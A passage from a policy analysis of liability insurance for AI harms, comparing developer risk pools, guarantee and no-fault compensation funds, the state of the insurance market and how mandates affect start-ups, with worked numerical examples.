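| B | $60bn | 10% | $3.3bn | $6bn | $2bn |
| C | $20bn | 20% | $3.3bn | $2bn | $4bn |
| D | $10bn | 40% | $3.3bn | $1bn | $8bn |
| E | $8bn | 10% | $3.3bn | $0.8bn | $2bn |
| F | $2bn | 10% | $3.3bn | $0.2bn | $2bn |

Under the equal split, F owes more than a year's revenue. Nuclear law avoids this problem by exempting reactors below 100 megawatts from the second layer. An equal split also requires a rule for counting members. If A and B merged, there would be five shares of $4 billion, and the merged company would owe $2.7 billion less than A and B would separately. Congress faced the same counting problem with small modular reactors and decided that a plant with several of them can count as one reactor. The operator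 of six 120-megawatt units would therefore owe up to $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million.

The revenue split is the easiest to pay, since each developer owes 10% of a year's revenue. However, A pays half the bill for an accident that D is four times as likely to cause. The risk split is fairer, but D would owe 80% of its revenue and might not be able to pay.

The three rules also reward safety differently. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that one of the six uses up the whole $20 billion, and D accounts for 0.4 points of it. If D halves its risk, the expected cost to the pool falls by $40 million a year. The saving goes to different developers under each rule:

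| Rule | D saves per year | A saves per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $6.7m | $6.7m |
| By revenue | $2m | $20m |
| By risk | $40m | $0 |

The risk split gives D the whole benefit of its own precaution, as an economist would want. But it leaves A with no financial reason to care what D does, because when D becomes safer, an accident becomes less likely but A's share of the bill rises just enough to keep A's expected payment the same.

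This is awkward for Friedman, who wants developers to pay in proportion to their riskiness and also to watch one another. These aims conflict less in Friedman's own plan because the developer at fault has already spent its money and the other five divide the rest of the bill. With the same figures, D's precaution would save A about $3 million a year if the five divided the bill by risk, and $8 million if they divided it equally.

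Measuring the risk is the harder problem. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, the number of parameters in a model and AI revenue, similar to the one that sets what American banks pay for deposit insurance. Those three figures mostly measure size, so a developer that spent a billion dollars on containment would owe the same as before. In practice, the formula might work much like the revenue split.

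Nuclear law also shows that a formula for dividing costs by risk can take many years to settle. In 2007 Congress required American nuclear suppliers to pay the country's contribution to an international accident fund, under a formula that was supposed to reflect risk. The Energy Department was still working on the formula in February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the industry was worried about how it would divide the cost.

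A law could require each developer to pay the mutual both a yearly premium based on its own safety and a retrospective premium based on its revenue. The yearly premium would reward D for its precautions, and the retrospective premium would give A a reason to check on D.

### Whether developers would police one another

The hope that they would comes mainly from the example of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear operators regulate themselves. It inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout reports that observers have found it very effective. After its warnings to one utility's managers had no effect, it took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

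INPO has this power partly because plant owners that left INPO would lose insurance they need to operate. Federal rules require owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site for stabilising and cleaning up their own plants. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, sells this insurance, and its members must belong to INPO.

Retrospective premiums don't seem to have led the nuclear industry to found INPO. Congress introduced the premiums in 1975, at $5 million per reactor, but the industry founded INPO only in 1979, after Three Mile Island frightened the public and raised the threat of much stricter regulation. The premiums may have been too small to matter. But fear for the industry's reputation looks like the stronger motive, and AI developers already have that fear without a pool. Trout and colleagues argue that a formal pool would reinforce it.

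Reactor owners also had less to lose by helping one another. Many sold electricity in separate territories, so a utility wouldn't lose customers by teaching another how to prevent leaks. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. In the example, A would gain $6.7 million a year under the equal split from making D safer, which is trivial compared with the value of a month's lead in a race for a $100 billion market. Friedman's law firms are a closer comparison because they also compete, but malpractice claims are common enough to show which firms are careless, whereas AI developers might get no such warning before a catastrophe.

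Competition law limits what developers can do together. Friedman expects courts to accept genuine safety agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, and suggests writing an exemption into the statute to remove any doubt. The exemption should be narrow, because a committee that agrees on how to contain models during tests could also agree to delay everyone's releases, or set a standard so expensive that no new company could meet it. An inspectorate like INPO, with its own staff, could see each developer's secrets and share only its findings. The regulator would still need a way to overrule the inspectorate if it tried to keep a new competitor out.

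### When members cannot or need not pay

A pool of six developers is fragile because each owes a large share. If the owners of three reactors failed to pay, the nuclear scheme would lose $474 million, or 3% of its second layer. Three of the six AI developers might be unable to pay if one caused the accident and went bankrupt and two others lost their customers. If the law limited each share to $3.3 billion, victims would then receive $10 billion of the $20 billion. If it made the remaining three cover the gap, each would owe $6.7 billion, and one of them might fail as well.

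Several developers could easily fail at once. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe might lead businesses to stop using the technology and investors to pull out, at a time when much of the stock market depends on AI. The pool would then bill its members just as their revenue was collapsing. A utility is in a better position because its customers still need electricity after an accident.

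Developers could reduce this danger by paying some of the money in advance. If six of them each paid in $333 million a year, they would have a $20 billion fund in ten years, before interest. They could also issue catastrophe bonds, whose investors place the full sum in a trust at the start, so that payment doesn't depend on whether any AI company survives. Trout and colleagues caution that this money is expensive and that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Either method gives up some of the main advantage of a retrospective premium, which is that developers pay almost nothing until something goes wrong.

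The pool also needs a rule for developers that leave. A careful developer might withdraw if it thought the others were becoming reckless, and a reckless one might withdraw just before its model caused harm. The simplest rule would require each developer to keep paying premiums for accidents involving any model that a pool member released during that developer's membership. This would make leaving slow, but a developer couldn't withdraw to avoid paying for a danger it already knew about.

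No such rule binds a developer that never joined the pool. Every American power reactor has a federal licence, so the government knows whom to bill. A foreign developer with no American business could ignore a bill from the US government, and someone who downloads its model's weights may not know that the pool exists. If the pool pays for harm from that model, its members are insuring a competitor that contributes nothing. If it doesn't, the victims of the blackout collect $20 billion when an American company's model caused it, but possibly nothing when a foreign company's model did. The United States could make membership a condition of selling AI to American customers. This would bring in foreign companies that want those customers, but it wouldn't affect weights that are already free to download.

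## Compensation funds when no insurer pays

A liability policy and a developers' pool both pay what some identifiable firm owes. If thieves download a model's weights, use the model to rob people and then vanish, the victims have nobody to sue and no policy to claim on. A compensation fund can pay the victims with money collected from others.

Insurance can also fail to cover a victim's losses for other reasons. The responsible party may be known but have neither insurance nor money. The law may not have required insurance because regulators had not yet classed the system as high-risk. The losses may exceed the policy's limit. Or nobody may be liable because nobody could have foreseen the harm.

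A guarantee fund compensates victims when the insurance policy required by law doesn't exist. It pays roughly what the policy would have paid, so the victim still needs a valid claim against somebody, even if that person is unidentified. A no-fault fund pays for a defined type of harm whether or not anyone was to blame, and the victim usually gives up the right to sue in return. New Zealand's accident scheme goes furthest, barring people from suing for compensation for the injuries it covers.

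### How motor, oil and vaccine funds work

European Union law requires every member state to have a body that pays victims of uninsured and unidentified cars. Britain has a similar body, the Motor Insurers' Bureau. According to its *2024 Annual Report and Accounts*, the bureau settled the claims of more than 34,000 victims that year and paid out more than £400 million, or about £12,000 per victim. The table compares the bureau with two American funds.

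| | British motor fund | US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | US vaccine injury programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays in | Motor insurers | Oil companies, in recent years nine cents a barrel | Vaccine makers, 75 cents a dose for each disease it prevents |
| What the victim must show | An uninsured or untraceable driver was liable | An oil spill caused the loss | A listed injury within a set time, or proof that the vaccine caused the injury |
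| Whether it recovers money from the culprit | Yes, but little | Yes, from the polluter | It can take over the victim's claim, but the law shields vaccine makers from many claims |

Hit-and-run accidents made up almost two-thirds of the British fund's new claims in 2024. The fund investigates these itself and decides what to award. If the victim can identify the uninsured driver, the fund pays the court judgment that an insurer should have paid. In 2024 it recovered £17.8 million from uninsured drivers and foreign counterparts, less than 5% of its payments. Insurers cover the rest through a levy, which the Motor Insurers' Bureau acknowledges raises the price of insurance for honest drivers.

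Much of the fund's work is therefore to reduce the number of uninsured drivers. In 2024 it sent about 960,000 letters to people it suspected of driving uninsured, and about 630,000 of them corrected their insurance status. TransportXtra's *Record 160,000 uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026) still reports an estimate of 300,000 uninsured cars on British roads every day. In Ireland, about 6.5% of vehicles were uninsured or unregistered at the end of 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *One in 15 vehicles on Irish roads uninsured or unregistered in 2025*. Unlike cars, AI agents have no number plates and police cannot pull them over, so an insurance mandate would probably leave a larger share of them uninsured.

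### The European Parliament's two positions

In its 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether the fund for uninsured robots should do more than fill gaps in cover. One fund could serve all smart robots, or each category could have its own. A public register would link each robot's number to its fund and list the fund's contributors and the limits of its liability for property damage.

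Parliament also left open whether contributors should pay a single fee when a robot goes on sale or regular contributions throughout its life. A single fee is easier to collect, but it is fixed before anyone knows how the robot will behave. If a software update in the third year doubles the accident rate, the fund can't charge more for robots already sold. Regular contributions solve that problem for robots, but not for a downloaded model, which anyone can copy without telling the fund.

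By 2020 the European Parliament was more cautious. In its resolution on AI liability, it rejected a taxpayer-funded European scheme (paragraph 25) but encouraged temporary national funds in the attached draft law (recital 22). The funds were meant for two situations: an event that harms many people and costs far more than the draft's maximum compensation, and harm from a system that is not yet classed as high-risk and so is not yet insured. Governments would have to publicise the fund and its conditions.

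These positions are compatible, because the funds in recital 22 are national and could raise their money from industry. But a temporary fund that opens after a disaster has had no time to collect levies, so taxpayers would probably have to pay at first. The recital is not binding, and no article of the draft obliges a country to act, so a victim in Belgium might receive money while a victim of the same accident in France received nothing.

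Under Article 8(3) of the draft, the operator of an AI system that is not on the high-risk list must compensate the victim if a stranger interferes with the system and is untraceable or has no money. If an untraceable thief hijacked a travel agency's booking agent and used it to steal from customers, the agency would have to pay, although the draft would not have required it to insure. The rule would not help if the thief ran a separate agent, because there would be no innocent operator to charge.

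The European Union's product liability directive, which did pass, leaves compensation schemes to national governments. These schemes can cover cases where no firm can be held liable or the liable firm is insolvent, and are "preferably not funded by public revenue". The directive's preamble, in a text from the Council of the EU, also allows for schemes outside liability law, such as those that pay for harm from medicines that were not defective.

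### Erdélyi and Erdélyi's guarantee schemes

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) argues that courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and that some AI systems behave in ways nobody can foresee. It proposes "AI guarantee schemes", named after the schemes that protect bank depositors, to pay victims in these cases and in others where a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive. Because these schemes would pay even when nobody is liable, they are closer to no-fault funds than to the motor guarantee funds.

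Existing agencies would run a separate scheme for each sector, such as health care or finance. AI firms would have to take part, because otherwise the most dangerous ones might be the most eager to join. Firms would pay in advance, in proportion to their risk, and neither taxpayers nor AI users would contribute. Victims would apply without suing, and those who accepted an award would give up their right to go to court.

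Much of this adapts a plan by the legal scholar Tracy Pearl for victims of self-driving cars in the United States. Pearl would tax both sellers and buyers of these cars because both benefit from them. Manufacturers could choose whether to join, but those that did would have to share data and take part in programmes to improve their designs. The fund would cover deaths and injuries in full, but not damage to property.

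Erdélyi and Erdélyi also want to change the test for negligence, and this would give their schemes more work. Under a well-known formula, a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*P* × *L* > *B*,

where *P* is the probability of the harm, *L* its size and *B* the cost of the precaution. They would add the social benefit of AI, *U*, to the right-hand side. Take a 1% chance of a €1 million loss and a precaution that costs €6,000. The expected loss is €10,000, so a firm that skips the precaution is negligent. If a court adds €5,000 for the social benefit, the right-hand side rises to €11,000 and the firm is no longer negligent. If a scheme then compensates the victim, the rest of the industry helps to pay for an accident that the firm could have prevented cheaply.

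### Newer proposals

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three responses to harm from AI agents in the United States: ordinary liability (the stick), immunity for firms that accept measures such as audits (the carrot), and no-fault compensation (the net). A legislature that offers immunity may also need to provide no-fault compensation, because immunity takes away some victims' claims.

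*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed no-fault scheme, modeled on vaccine injury compensation, for regulatory sandboxes, which are trials under relaxed rules. Russia requires participants in its sandboxes to insure. Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* objects to rules that leave compensation mainly to the participating firms. There is a fair case for public money, since the government has allowed an experiment on people who may not know about it. But if the state pays for everything, a firm has less reason to design a careful test.

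In April 2026 the South African government (2026) published a draft AI policy that proposed an "AI Insurance Superfund" for people and organisations harmed by AI when liability is hard to determine. The passages describing the fund do not specify who would pay into it. The government withdrew the whole draft barely two weeks later, according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

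South Africa's draft AI policy modelled its AI compensation fund on the country's Road Accident Fund, which gets its money from a fuel levy and which The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* calls "embattled". This was an odd choice because road accident victims must still prove that a driver was at fault, while the AI fund was supposed to help people who could not prove fault.

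### A theft from 1,000 small firms

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the accounts of 1,000 small firms and takes €20,000 from each, €20 million in total. Nobody can trace the agent or the person who started it. The EU directive compensates only natural persons, so it would not help the firms. If Parliament's 2020 draft had become law and its high-risk list had included such agents, Article 5(2) would have limited the firms' combined compensation to €1 million, or €1,000 each, even if the police had found a solvent operator.

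Now suppose the country requires operators of AI agents to carry €5 million of cover per event and has a guarantee fund for cases where they don't. The fund pays what the missing policy should have paid, so each firm receives €5,000. The law would have to make clear that the fund covers deliberate theft, which an ordinary liability policy excludes. Germany's motor fund already pays when a driver causes a crash on purpose.

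A no-fault fund might pay up to €10,000 per victim, with no limit on the total paid for one event. It would have to cover financial losses, which many no-fault schemes do not. Each affected firm would receive €10,000 and give up its right to sue.

The difference matters if the police later find the thief with €8 million left. The guarantee fund has a claim for the €5 million it paid, and the firms have claims for the other €15 million. If they share the money in proportion to their claims, the fund recovers €2 million and the firms €6 million. The no-fault fund, by contrast, has taken over the firms' claims, so it keeps the whole €8 million.

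| | First payment to each firm | Later payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee fund | €5,000 | €6,000 | €11,000 |
| No-fault fund | €10,000 | €0 | €10,000 |

Most small firms would probably still prefer the no-fault fund, because they need the money at once and the police may never find the thief. A law could let them take the fund's payment and keep their claims for the unpaid half.

### Levies and the incentive to be careful

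A flat levy gives AI firms little reason to reduce their risk, as do state fuel-tank funds that charge every owner the same rate. Suppose 1,000 AI firms share a fund's expected costs of €10 million a year equally, so that each pays €10,000. If a firm that accounts for €40,000 of those costs halves its risk, the fund saves €20,000 a year, but the firm's own levy falls by only €20. If the levy matched each firm's risk exactly, the firm would save the full €20,000.

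Erdélyi and Erdélyi favour risk-based levies for this reason, but concede that they are complex to run. Such levies are especially hard to apply to untraceable agents, because the fund can't charge a developer for thefts that nobody can connect to its model. The fund could instead charge for features that make agents hard to trace. A developer might pay less if its agents carried an identifier that banks could check, and more if it published a model's weights, since a thief could then remove the identifier.

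Recovering money from those at fault would also help preserve their incentive to be careful, but the British motor fund's results suggest that an AI fund would not recover much. Uninsured drivers often have little money. A careless software company might have more, so an AI fund should pursue companies even after it has paid the victims.

### Proving that AI caused the loss

Victims claiming from a no-fault fund do not have to prove fault, but they must still show that an AI system caused their loss. This can be difficult because a criminal typing commands by hand or a dishonest bookkeeper could also have emptied a victim's accounts. If the fund pays only when AI was responsible, theft victims have a reason to blame AI. Even Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs which model had broken in, and a small firm would have much less evidence.

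Fraud is a particular danger when nobody can find the culprit to give another account of events. The Motor Insurers' Bureau's *£4 million dishonest claim dismissed following MIB investigation* describes a claim over an accident with an untraced driver. Surveillance showed that the claimant's daily activities did not match the reported disability. Such checks protect the fund, but they cost money and delay honest claims.

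The vaccine programme reduces the burden of proof by presuming causation when a listed injury appears within a set time. An AI fund could similarly presume that an AI agent was responsible if bank records showed the same unusual sequence of transfers from hundreds of accounts within minutes. The fund would sometimes pay victims of ordinary malware by mistake. For thefts like this one, a fund covering all large cyberattacks might be simpler and fairer, since the firms lose the same amount whether a person, ordinary malware or an AI agent took the money.

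### When one event empties the fund

The British motor fund expects to pay about £3 billion for existing claims, but at the end of 2024 it held only £236 million in investments, plus some cash. It can operate with so little in reserve because insurers must reimburse its costs and the number of accidents changes little from year to year. Queensland's motor accident insurance regulator, MAIC, reports that the state's fund for victims of uninsured and unidentified vehicles was in strong enough financial condition to reduce its levy for 2025–26.

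AI losses could be far less steady. In 2020, Erdélyi and Erdélyi called a crisis large enough to exhaust an AI fund a "highly remote possibility", and so saw little need for extra levies after an event. That assumption looks weaker now that so many businesses depend on the same few models.

If the no-fault fund has saved €50 million, it can easily pay the 1,000 firms their €10 million. But if the agent robs 100,000 firms, the fund owes €1 billion and can pay each firm only €500. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the American oil fund could spend at most $1 billion on a single incident, and the disaster cost tens of billions. BP was known and rich enough to pay, so victims did not have to depend on the fund, but victims of an untraceable agent would have to.

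A fund can prepare for this by collecting more in advance, reserving the right to charge its members again after a disaster, as the nuclear pool does, or arranging a government loan. To pay the 100,000 firms in full under its rules, the fund would have to borrow €950 million. Repaying that over 20 years would take €47.5 million a year before interest, almost five times its ordinary levy. Some of the firms making those payments would not have existed when the theft happened.

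## Objections: an immature market and barriers to new firms

Governments can require firms to buy insurance much more easily than they can require insurers to sell it. If no insurer will cover a firm's AI system, a mandate amounts to a ban. If insurers will cover only rich firms, the mandate protects those firms from new competitors. Both dangers are real in 2026, though they are much greater for some kinds of AI than for others.

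### What insurers sell in 2026

Many American businesses probably still have some AI cover without having asked for it. CSIS explains that insurers wrote most standard policies before generative AI spread, and that the broad wording is generally understood to include it. Insurers call this "silent" cover because the policies do not mention AI, and they are now preparing to remove it. More than 60 insurers filed to exclude AI in 2026, mostly using three standard clauses available since January. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. In July, the company that drafts the clauses confirmed it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

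An approval gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, so the 80% figure doesn't show how many policies exclude it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but says it has no current plans to use it. CSIS expects that exclusions could first become normal in the next round of renewals.

Another CSIS figure makes cover look scarcer than it is. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report from the insurers' think tank the Geneva Association, compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight types of business policy. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded and treats this as evidence that the industry is retreating. But the table adapts one that the broker Aon published in 2023, so it can't show what insurers have done since. Many of the gaps also have little to do with AI. An employment policy, for example, doesn't pay for product recalls of any kind. In the same table,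 cover for injury and property damage, the losses that most mandates address, is still available under product and general liability policies.

Some insurers sell policies designed for AI. The specialist Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policies, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so a clinic that uses ChatGPT may not benefit from it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers expressly cover some losses, exclude others and do not mention the rest.

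Whether these specialist limits are enough depends on how much cover the mandate requires. The building firm whose AI agent schedules cranes could probably buy $5 million of cover. A frontier developer under Trout's narrow mandate would need at least $2 billion, 40 times the largest specialist limit.

### Whether the shortage will last

Jia and colleagues judge generative AI by nine criteria of insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. They find that it violates some outright, all of which concern the insurer's ability to estimate losses. The problems include that the largest possible loss is too big and that customers know far more than the insurer about how they use AI. Jia and colleagues stress that these judgments are subjective and apply to traditional insurance methods.

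Customers want the cover. In a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries, over 90% said their firms needed insurance for AI risks, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% extra for it. The survey report calls this willingness to pay surprisingly high. Demand was strongest among firms that had already suffered severe AI failures, a sign of the adverse selection that a mandate could reduce.

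Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that several kinds of existing policy already cover it without mentioning AI, and that policies written for AI will grow as cyber insurance did, from a tiny market to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Their most useful point for anyone designing a mandate is that courts and lawmakers should consider each type of liability separately. Insurers who fear billion-dollar copyright claims may still be willing to cover a load dropped by an AI-operated crane, because they have long insured crane accidents.

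Their prediction is less reassuring about timing, because cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and a mandate that starts in 2028 needs insurers by then. Silent cover is also a poor basis for a mandate, because nobody knows what it includes until a court decides. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

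Regulators could easily remove some of this uncertainty. In 2019 Lloyd's began requiring its underwriters to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, and CSIS wants American regulators to set a deadline for insurers to do the same for AI. Some insurers would then exclude AI, but legislatures would know how much cover existed before requiring anyone to buy it.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that it would help to create the market. Guaranteed customers would give insurers a reason to hire specialists, and insurers would learn from claims what to charge. This is persuasive for ordinary accidents across many firms, but less so when only a few firms must insure. Suppose 10,000 small firms must insure, and each has a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the accidents are independent, insurers would see about 100 claims a year, and between 80 and 120 in most years, so they would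 soon have a fair idea of the right price. If only five frontier developers must insure, each with the same 1% chance, insurers would see one claim every 20 years on average, and by then the models would be very different.

For those few developers, insurers would have to rely on testing. In *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, Rosanes (2026) reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, complains that standard AI benchmarks measure what a model can do, while insurers need to know how and how often it fails. Gallagher Re also objects that developers keep some of their most capable models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, away from independent evaluators. A mandate could help, because a developer that cannot operate without a policy has a strong reason to let an insurer test its model.

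Insurance Europe, the European insurers' association, disagrees that a mandate would help. In its January 2025 position paper, it argues that compulsory insurance combined with strict liability works only if the risks are similar enough and the market has sufficient data, adequate competition, insurers that want to sell, and enough reinsurance. It thinks AI does not adequately meet any of these conditions, and warns that a mandate could raise premiums and make policyholders less careful. It also points out that AI has no equivalent of the vehicle register, so officials would struggle to find the operators required to insure.

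Insurers would gain customers from a mandate, so their opposition is some evidence that they doubt they could price the risk. Their objection that the risks are dissimilar applies most strongly to a law covering all high-risk AI, like the European Parliament's, and much less to one covering only AI-controlled cranes. A legislature could also create the missing register, as aviation authorities have done for drones.

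### When requiring cover makes sense

In *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, Faure and Li (2022) set two main conditions for any insurance mandate. Evidence should show that the activity could cause more harm than the liable firm can pay for, and insurers should already offer enough cover.

The first condition would exclude many systems that regulators call high-risk. Faure and Li imagine a restaurant robot that spills food on a customer's expensive dress. The owner can pay for the dress, so there is no need to make the owner insure against that. If the robot badly burns several customers, the claims might bankrupt the restaurant, and the case for a mandate becomes much better. They also doubt that recruitment software, which the AI Act classes as high-risk because it can treat applicants unfairly, would usually bankrupt anyone. (A class action by thousands of rejected applicants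 might.)

The building firm probably meets both conditions. A frontier developer meets the first if the accident is large enough, but it fails the second because nobody sells $2 billion of AI cover. So a strict reading of Faure and Li would rule out a mandate for the accidents that most worry its supporters.

The second condition can also become circular. If owners with little to lose don't buy insurance voluntarily, insurers have few customers and no reason to develop policies, and the market that is supposed to come before the mandate never appears. Faure and Li partly avoid this by recommending a duty to provide some form of financial security, which could be a bank guarantee, a bond or the firm's own reserves. BP, for example, paid for the Deepwater Horizon disaster without insurance. Faure and Li also note that every international convention with such a duty accepts alternatives to insurance.

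Letting firms use reserves or bank guarantees in place of insurance mostly helps firms like BP. A start-up has no reserves, and a bank will want collateral before it guarantees anything. Faure and Li's more promising suggestion for small firms is risk-sharing, in which firms in the same business agree to pay one another's claims. Many hospitals cover malpractice this way. If 200 small firms with medical AI products each paid $50,000 a year, they would have $10 million for that year's claims. The firms might also be better than an insurer at spotting a careless member.

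### What a minimum premium does to a start-up

Suppose the cheapest policy that satisfies the law costs $2 million a year, whatever the size of the firm.

| Firm's yearly revenue | Premium as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $5m | 40% |
| $100m | 2% |
| $1bn | 0.2% |
| $20bn | 0.01% |

The first firm would probably close or sell itself to the last one. The $2 million is plausible, because $25 million of cover would cost that much at 8% of the limit, in the middle of the range that insurers mentioned to Trout for catastrophe cover. At 0.5%, the top of the usual range for cyber insurance, the same cover would cost $125,000, or 2.5% of the start-up's revenue. The size of the barrier therefore depends heavily on how much insurers charge for risks they don't understand.

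Part of the premium is a cost the start-up ought to bear. If it has a 1% chance each year of causing a $25 million accident, the expected harm is $250,000 a year, or 5% of its revenue. A firm that can't afford that stays in business only because other people bear its risk.

The remaining $1.75 million is harder to defend. It covers the insurer's expenses, profit and capital, plus the extra that insurers charge when they are unsure of the odds, which economists call "insurer ambiguity". An established firm with a long record can often negotiate this down. Gallagher Re warns that without better tests, insurers may fall back on "scale and brand as proxies for safety". That would favour large developers and push more businesses towards the same few models, making simultaneous losses more likely.

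Charging by use instead of a flat minimum would remove much of the start-up's disadvantage. If an insurer charged $2,000 for each clinic that uses a diagnostic system, a start-up with ten clinics would pay $20,000 and a competitor with 10,000 clinics would pay $20 million. But the insurer still has to examine each system, which costs about the same however few customers the system has. A $100,000 examination would take 2% of the start-up's revenue before it bought any cover. If the start-up builds on another company's model, insurers could share a single examination of the model and separately examine only what the start-up has added.

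### Size thresholds and the frontier

A legislature could exempt firms with less than, say, $100 million in revenue. An exemption would save the start-up $2 million a year but leave its victims with a claim against a company that has very little money. The three-person company whose agent ordered the wrong drug for a care home had $50,000. For injuries like that one, requiring a small policy would be better than an exemption.

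A sharp threshold also discourages growth. A firm with $99 million in revenue would have to pay $2 million for insurance if it earned another $1 million, so it might stop growing or split in two. The required cover could instead rise gradually between $100 million and $200 million of revenue.

Thresholds work better for a mandate aimed only at catastrophes. Its supporters can argue that frontier development is already so expensive and concentrated that insurance would hardly change who takes part. At the prices Trout heard, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, if any insurer sold it. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, the FRONTIER Act's minimum, would spend another 3.6% to 6% on premiums.

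That is affordable for the leaders but not for the companies trying to catch up. Mistral had revenue of about $30 million in mid-2025, so the same policy would have cost it between four and seven times that amount. Trout acknowledges that a badly designed mandate could create "a larger moat for well-resourced firms". There is reason to be careful about making entry harder in an industry with few competitors. Exempting smaller developers protects competition, but one of them might then cause a catastrophe while uninsured.

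### Open-source projects and universities

An open-source project may have no revenue, no legal owner and no list of users. Such a project could not afford any premium, and insurers would struggle to set one because, as Jia and colleagues note, other people can modify or misuse an open model after its release.

For most free models built by volunteers, the duty to insure should fall on the business that puts the model to use. A hospital that runs a free diagnostic model can insure against the model's mistakes as it would for one it had bought. The volunteers would owe no premium, and an injured patient could still claim on the hospital's policy.

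This doesn't work when a criminal uses the model, as in the ambulance case. A developer that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to pay for some of the risk of publishing it. An exemption should therefore depend on the model's abilities and the developer's resources. If it covered anything with an open licence, a rich company could avoid the mandate by giving its weights away.

Universities are in between. They have money and usually some liability insurance, but a $2 million premium would take a fifth of a $10 million research grant. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophes exempts them from liability altogether. That seems reasonable for a laboratory studying small models, but less so for one that trains a model as capable as a company's. A government that pays for such research could promise to cover the liability itself, which would protect the public without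 making researchers buy a commercial policy.

### Insurers as licensing authorities

Faure and Li warn that a duty that operators could meet only by buying insurance would turn insurers into "de facto licensors of AI". An official who refuses a licence must usually give reasons, and the applicant can appeal, but an insurer can decline to cover a new medical system without explanation or appeal, even if the system would save many patients.

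CSIS concedes that insurers are "neither democratically accountable nor required to weigh public interests", but argues that detailed legislation has often been politically impossible or out of date by the time it passed. That is a fair argument for letting insurers write safety conditions, but it does not justify giving them the final decision on who may enter the industry.

An insurer may refuse a firm because its system is dangerous or because the system is unfamiliar. A mandate is supposed to stop firms with dangerous systems, but stopping a firm only because its system is unfamiliar just protects its competitors. A regulator could require insurers to give written reasons for a refusal, and let the firm prove its ability to pay in some other way if the reasons were poor. Unfair refusals are more likely if the insurer is a mutual owned by the firm's rivals. Trout points out that American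 law shields insurers from many antitrust claims but not from claims over boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. But it might be hard to prove that a refusal was arbitrary when experts disagree about how safe the newcomer's model is.

### What governments did when cover disappeared

Insurers can withdraw cover very quickly. CSIS reports that ships in the Strait of Hormuz lost their liability cover for war risks on 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and they cut back terrorism cover afterwards. Trout reports that major building projects and commercial aviation then stopped, because bank loans often require such cover. Besides creating the terrorism reinsurance scheme, the US government sold airlines emergency war-risk cover until 2014.

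Banks imposed that requirement, whereas Pennsylvania's doctors faced a legal one. A 1975 state law made malpractice insurance compulsory for most doctors and hospitals. Around 2001 the market shrank sharply: the insurer PHICO collapsed, and St. Paul, one of the largest malpractice insurers in the country, stopped selling the cover. Pennsylvania kept the mandate but changed how doctors could meet it:

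- A joint underwriting association, which the 1975 law had created, went on selling policies to doctors who could not find one elsewhere.
- A 2002 law required $1 million of cover per incident, but doctors had to buy only the first $500,000 from an insurer. A state fund provided the rest and charged doctors and hospitals for it.
- The insurers' part was due to rise to $750,000 in 2006 and later to $1 million, unless the state's insurance commissioner found that they could not supply it.

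For several years the state also paid some or all of the doctors' charges, partly with money from a cigarette tax.

Doctors could keep practising legally, and patients kept the full $1 million of protection. But the commissioner repeatedly found that insurers could not supply more cover, and the $500,000 split was still in place more than 20 years later. The fund also raised roughly what it needed each year instead of saving for future claims, so new doctors helped pay for mistakes from earlier years.

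Compulsory insurance would suit hospitals and small businesses that use AI, because there are thousands of them and their accidents would be fairly regular. It would work much less well for half a dozen frontier developers, because one catastrophe could cost more than all of them together could pay.

### Four remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | How it works | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Phasing in | The required cover starts low and rises | Victims of large accidents in the early years |
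| Suspension | Firms may operate uninsured while no cover is on sale | Victims of any accident during the suspension |
| Assigned risk | Each insurer must accept a share of rejected applicants | Insurers and their other customers |
| Public reinsurance | The government bears part of the insurers' losses | Taxpayers, unless the government charges enough |

**Phasing in** the requirement is the simplest option. A law could require $5 million of cover in the first year and $25 million by the fifth. Pennsylvania's rule is a good model because the increase was automatic unless an official found that the market was not ready. If each increase had needed a new vote, firms could have prevented it just by lobbying for delay. Even so, Pennsylvania's increase did not take effect in two decades, so an AI law might also need a final date for the increase.

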